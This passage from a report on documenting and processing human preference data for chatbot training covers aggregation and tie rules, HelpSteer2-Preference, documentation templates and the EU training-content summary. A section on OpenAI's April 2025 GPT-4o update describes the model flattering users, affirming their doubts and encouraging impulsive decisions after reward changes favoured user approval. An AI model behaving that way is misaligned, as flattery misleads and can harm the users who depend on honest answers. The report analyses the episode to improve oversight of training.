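The sequence of methods mattered more than which model or groups the researchers used. Sequences ending with GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least, while those ending with DPO were among the worst. When a model already favoured one group, further DPO on a balanced mixture changed that preference little, and undoing a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing answers. The same pipeline can therefore produce different behaviour from a different starting model, so at least the main comparisons in a sensitivity test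 are worth repeating on a second model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality couldn't suit them all.

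A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what had changed in training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

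As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering response 1 point below an honest one, and three changes each favour the flattering response, by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 points. With any one change, the honest response still wins by at least 0.5 points. With all three, the flattering response wins by 0.2, a reversal that would be missed by testing each change separately.

OpenAI evaluated the combined update before releasing it. The model did well on automatic tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the positive results. User approval was a poor check because one of the new reward signals also measured user approval.

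The case shows that a model trained on a changed mix of feedback can pass a large developer's tests and reach users with an obvious fault. It doesn't show how much of the fault came from the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, and it said that memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases. Nor is the case evidence about majority voting or filters, since OpenAI changed how much one source of feedback counted relative to the others. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good.

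## Recording the choices so that others can check them

Nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, because only OpenAI had the data and the training settings. Outsiders can check a developer's processing if the developer writes down each choice and publishes as much of the data as possible.

Releasing the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset exposed a problem that a written description would not have revealed. After Wang and colleagues submitted their paper, a maintainer of RewardBench told them that 42 of their prompts shared at least seven consecutive words with prompts in the benchmark. Many of the overlaps came from stock openings, such as asking the chatbot to act as a novelist. When the researchers retrained their reward model without those prompts, its score fell only from 93.7% to 93.3%.

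Different readers need different parts of a record. A developer repeating the run needs exact rules, including those for awkward cases. An outside evaluator needs to know what the developer removed and which alternatives it tried. Researchers who reuse the data need the instructions to raters, or they may misread a +3. Raters may want to know what happened to their answers. In the running example, the rater who entered −3 would learn that Nvidia's rule drops that score.

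### A template, filled in for HelpSteer2-Preference

The left column of this table is a template that any developer can use. The other columns apply it to HelpSteer2-Preference, whose paper describes the processing in more detail than most papers do.

| What to record | HelpSteer2-Preference | What the paper leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact question and scale** | Raters scored each response on five qualities, then compared the two on six grades with no tie, or chose "Neither response is valid". The paper prints the ranking rules. | Most of the examples in the guidelines |
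| **Prompts and responses** | The prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Nvidia excluded unsafe content and personal information. | How Nvidia decided which response to show first |
| **Raters and pay** | Scale AI, a data-labelling company, hired the raters. Pay depended on the project, the skills needed and local living costs. | The number of raters, their countries, their pay rates and how many comparisons each one judged |
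| **Labels per comparison** | Three to five, though under 10% of comparisons had fewer than three usable labels | How many comparisons had three, four or five |
| **Tie rule** | The form had no tie option. Nvidia dropped comparisons whose average rounded to 0. | How many raters wrote that the responses were equal, as some did in their comments |
| **Aggregation rule** | The average of the three closest scores, rounded to a whole number | Which three scores to use when two sets are equally close |
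| **Filters, with what each one removed** | The limit on spread removed 10% of comparisons. The rule on zero averages removed 22% of the rest and left 7,118. | The topics of the removed comparisons, and whose votes the rules dropped most often |
| **Target, smoothing, weight and margin** | A target of 1 and a weight of 1, 2 or 3 in the best model, without smoothing or a margin | Whether Nvidia tried soft labels |
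| **Reason for each choice** | Forced choices make raters look harder for differences. The filters remove labels that the researchers consider unreliable. | Why the limit on spread is 2, and why the weights are 1, 2 and 3 |
| **Alternatives tried** | Keeping wide spreads, averaging all scores, two other losses, and preferences derived from helpfulness scores | Results with several random seeds, and results on the removed comparisons |
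| **Who decided** | The paper has eight authors. | Who made each choice, and whether they consulted raters or users |

The missing detail in the aggregation rule could stop another developer from reproducing the labels. Suppose five raters enter −3, −3, −1, +1 and +1. The three lowest scores span 2 points, and so do the three highest, so the published rule allows either group to be used. The lowest three average −2.33, so the comparison would enter training as "response 1 is better". The highest three average 0.33, which rounds to 0, so Nvidia would drop the comparison.

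The number of raters also matters. Three to five judgments on each of about 10,000 comparisons add up to 30,000 to 50,000, which could have come from 50 people or 5,000. If 50 people shared the work equally, one person's habits would affect 2% of the data. Nvidia did report the number of raters and countries for the later HelpSteer3-Preference, so the information was not too hard to collect.

Under "alternatives tried", a developer should list the pipelines that did worse or made no difference, along with any sensitivity results. Readers who see only the best pipeline can't judge how much of its advantage came from luck.

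The table records the rules, and a separate file can record how they affected each answer. It needs one row per judgment, with the comparison, a code for the rater, the raw answer, any rule that excluded it, and the comparison's final target, weight and margin. Five raters on each of 10,000 comparisons would produce only 50,000 rows. The developer should also publish the processing script. In their reproducibility statement, Wang and colleagues refer readers to a written description of the processing, but it leaves unclear which three scores to average. A script would have to specify them.

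### What existing forms cover

Researchers have several forms for documenting datasets. Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018, taking the idea from the datasheets that come with electronic components. That year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for collections of language data. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) provides a set of questions for datasets that crowdworkers label. The European Union has a compulsory template for summarising the data used to train general-purpose AI models.

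| Form | Raters | Disagreement and aggregation | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for datasets | Who they were and how much they earned | Only a general question about cleaning and labelling | The same general question, plus whether the developer kept the raw data |
| Data statements | Age, gender, native language, training and similar details | Nothing specific | Why the developer chose these texts |
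| CrowdWorkSheets | How the developer chose and paid them | What analysis of disagreement the developer did, and how individual answers relate to the final labels | How the developer defined and checked quality |
| EU template | A general description at most | Nothing | Only steps to respect copyright and remove illegal content |

Díaz and colleagues come closest to covering what preference data needs. A careful response to their question about individual answers and final labels would cover aggregation and ties, but a developer could write "we used majority vote" without saying what happened when the vote was tied.

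None of these forms has a question about smoothing, weights or margins. These settings can be left out of both the dataset's documentation and the model's, because dataset publishers may never learn how others train on their data, and people who train models may not think of a margin as part of the data. A developer who publishes the dataset and trains the model should record everything in one place.

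### How far the EU template reaches

The EU's AI Act requires companies that place a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what goes in it. The summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment, so human feedback is within its scope.

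Human feedback belongs in a section for "other sources of data", which covers datasets labelled by people the company commissioned and human data used in reinforcement learning. The company ticks "yes" and writes a short description. It doesn't have to report how many raters it used, what it asked them or what it did when they disagreed. The rules are stricter for AI feedback, where the company must name the model that gave it if that model is on the market.

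The template's section on data processing doesn't fill the gap, because it covers copyright and illegal content and explicitly leaves out choices about which data to select to make a model more capable. The European Commission also decided to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Companies report the amount of text as one of three broad ranges, the largest being more than 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Ten thousand comparisons of 1,000 tokens each come to 10 million tokens, a millionth of that amount, so preference data has no visible effect on the reported range.

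These limits suit the template's main purpose, which is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. They suit two of its other stated aims less well, which are to let researchers assess a model's limitations and to help companies that build on a model judge the diversity of its data. On contested topics, a chatbot's limitations and the diversity of its data both depend partly on who the raters were.

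Still, companies can't ignore the template as they can the voluntary forms. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission plans to review the template and revise it where necessary. Adding questions about the number of raters, the tie rule and the aggregation rule would take a few lines, and the answers would reveal very little about how to build a competing model.

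### What developers disclose now

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) shows how little information a company can give when filling in the template. Its first version is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after the model came out. Under "other sources of data", OpenAI wrote two sentences, stating that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on many tasks and that experienced professionals helped create examples of knowledge work. It did not mention ratings or comparisons there. OpenAI also wrote that it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT, but did not specify whether that includes the thumbs ratings behind the GPT-4o episode. It entered "N/A" in an optional box for further information about data processing.

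Other large developers' summaries get similar grades in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. The researchers found 80 summaries and listed 46 more models that they think need one but for which they couldn't find any. They grade each summary for transparency and usefulness:

| Models | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
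| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |

The grades cover all the training data, so a good one doesn't mean that a developer explained its use of human feedback.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, several of which concern human-made data and data processing. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators between the two editions. IBM scored 95, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

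Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 model, gives OpenAI 0 on the sources of its human-made data, the instructions to the people who made it, and their pay and working conditions. It also gives OpenAI 0 on all three indicators for data processing. The system card that OpenAI published with the model says that the processing "includes rigorous filtering to maintain data quality", but the scorers found no substantive information in that statement. It could describe removing duplicate web pages or deleting every comparison on which raters disagreed.

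A high score on these indicators wouldn't guarantee a usable record either. In Stanford CRFM's example of a full answer about processing methods, all six steps concern material such as web pages and images rather than human judgments. A company can also earn the point for working conditions by disclosing that it doesn't know what they are.

"Open" often means only that anyone can download the finished model, so an open model may be no better documented than a closed one. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for a data recipe, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied it. The Allen Institute for AI releases more, including the data and code for its Olmo models, but much of their preference data comes from AI models, so it reveals less about how to handle human disagreement.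 Nvidia released HelpSteer2-Preference along with a Nemotron reward model and a chatbot trained on it, so outsiders can follow human judgments through to a finished model.

### Why individual labels matter more than a description

Suppose Nvidia's rule gives a comparison with five raters a final score of +1, and the three closest scores were all +1. The other two could each be any of the six possible scores, so there are 21 possible sets of scores. In one set, all five raters slightly prefer B, while in another, three slightly prefer B and two strongly prefer A. A reader can't determine which of these happened, even with a perfect description of the rule, but anyone with the five scores can apply every rule in the earlier sections.

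*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) describes four levels of detail at which developers release labels. For preference data, each level allows more checks:

| What the developer releases | What other people can do with it |
|---|---|
| One combined label per comparison | Train on the developer's choice |
| The number of raters who gave each answer | Try other rules for ties, majorities, filters and soft labels |
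| Each rater's answers, under a code | Also weight raters by reliability, correct for how they use the scale, and look for groups who judge alike |
| Each rater's answers and background | Also compare known groups and choose a balanced jury |

Much of the evidence on disagreement exists only because researchers had the individual answers. Zhang and colleagues used MultiPref to study the causes of disagreement, Jha used it to compare crowdworkers with experts, and Huang and colleagues used it to test reliability weights. The people who collected MultiPref could hardly have anticipated all these uses in a written description.

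HelpSteer2 has no rater codes, so Huang and colleagues had to use each answer's position in the list to guess who gave it. A random code for each rater would have made this guess unnecessary.

Researchers can also misread labels that come without a description. Someone who didn't know that Nvidia told annotators to favour the shorter of two tied responses might conclude that people naturally prefer short answers. A developer can still write a missing description later from old instructions and emails, but no one can recover five separate votes if only their average was kept.

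### Privacy, trade secrets, gaming and cost

Publishing individual labels can compromise raters' privacy, because someone who has judged 500 responses about religion, politics and health has revealed a good deal about their opinions. Replacing names with random codes helps, particularly if each dataset uses new codes so that nobody can track a rater across datasets. The company that hired the raters can issue the codes, so the developer never needs the raters' names.

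Raters' background information is harder to protect, and *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* calls it "tricky to share responsibly". Seven characteristics with four possible values each make 16,384 combinations, so in a pool of 1,000 raters, many would have a combination that no one else has. A developer can publish one or two broad characteristics and show the rest only to auditors. Written comments need checking too, because people mention their jobs and home towns. Raters should know before they start what the developer will publish.

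Companies also object that their methods are trade secrets. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the labels, which are expensive to collect and which a competitor could train on. The argument is much weaker for the rules for processing them, because a competitor would gain little from knowing that a company counts a tie as half a vote. Nvidia published both its rules and its data while its reward model ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench. But Nvidia mainly sells chips and benefits when other companies train models, so a company that sells a chatbot would give up more by publishing.

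An auditor can check private data without publishing it. The auditor runs the processing script on the raw answers, confirms that the output matches the file used in training, and reports how many comparisons each filter removed by topic and by group of raters. The developer can publish the raw file's cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the file does) before training starts, to prove that nobody has edited the file since then.

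Raters who know how their answers will be processed may change them. If they know that the developer averages ratings, they may exaggerate, as described earlier. If they know that it drops outliers, they may guess what the others will say and stay close to it, which would raise agreement and hide real differences. Developers can largely avoid both problems by publishing the rules after they finish collecting the data. When users give ratings continuously, collection doesn't end, so a developer may have to keep some details private, such as how it detects coordinated voting, while still publishing how much the ratings count.

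Developers can game a record by filling every field with vague phrases like "rigorous filtering". Asking for numbers makes this harder, because an auditor can test a claim like "We removed 22% of the remaining comparisons because their average rounded to zero".

Keeping a record takes little work if a developer starts before collecting the data, because the script produces the counts and the team only has to write down its reasons. Reconstructing a record years later can be difficult or impossible. The European Commission recognizes this and lets developers of models released before August 2025 leave gaps in the summary if they explain why they can't fill them. The "alternatives tried" entry is the only demanding one, because it can require training more models. A small team can instead report only how many labels each alternative rule changes.
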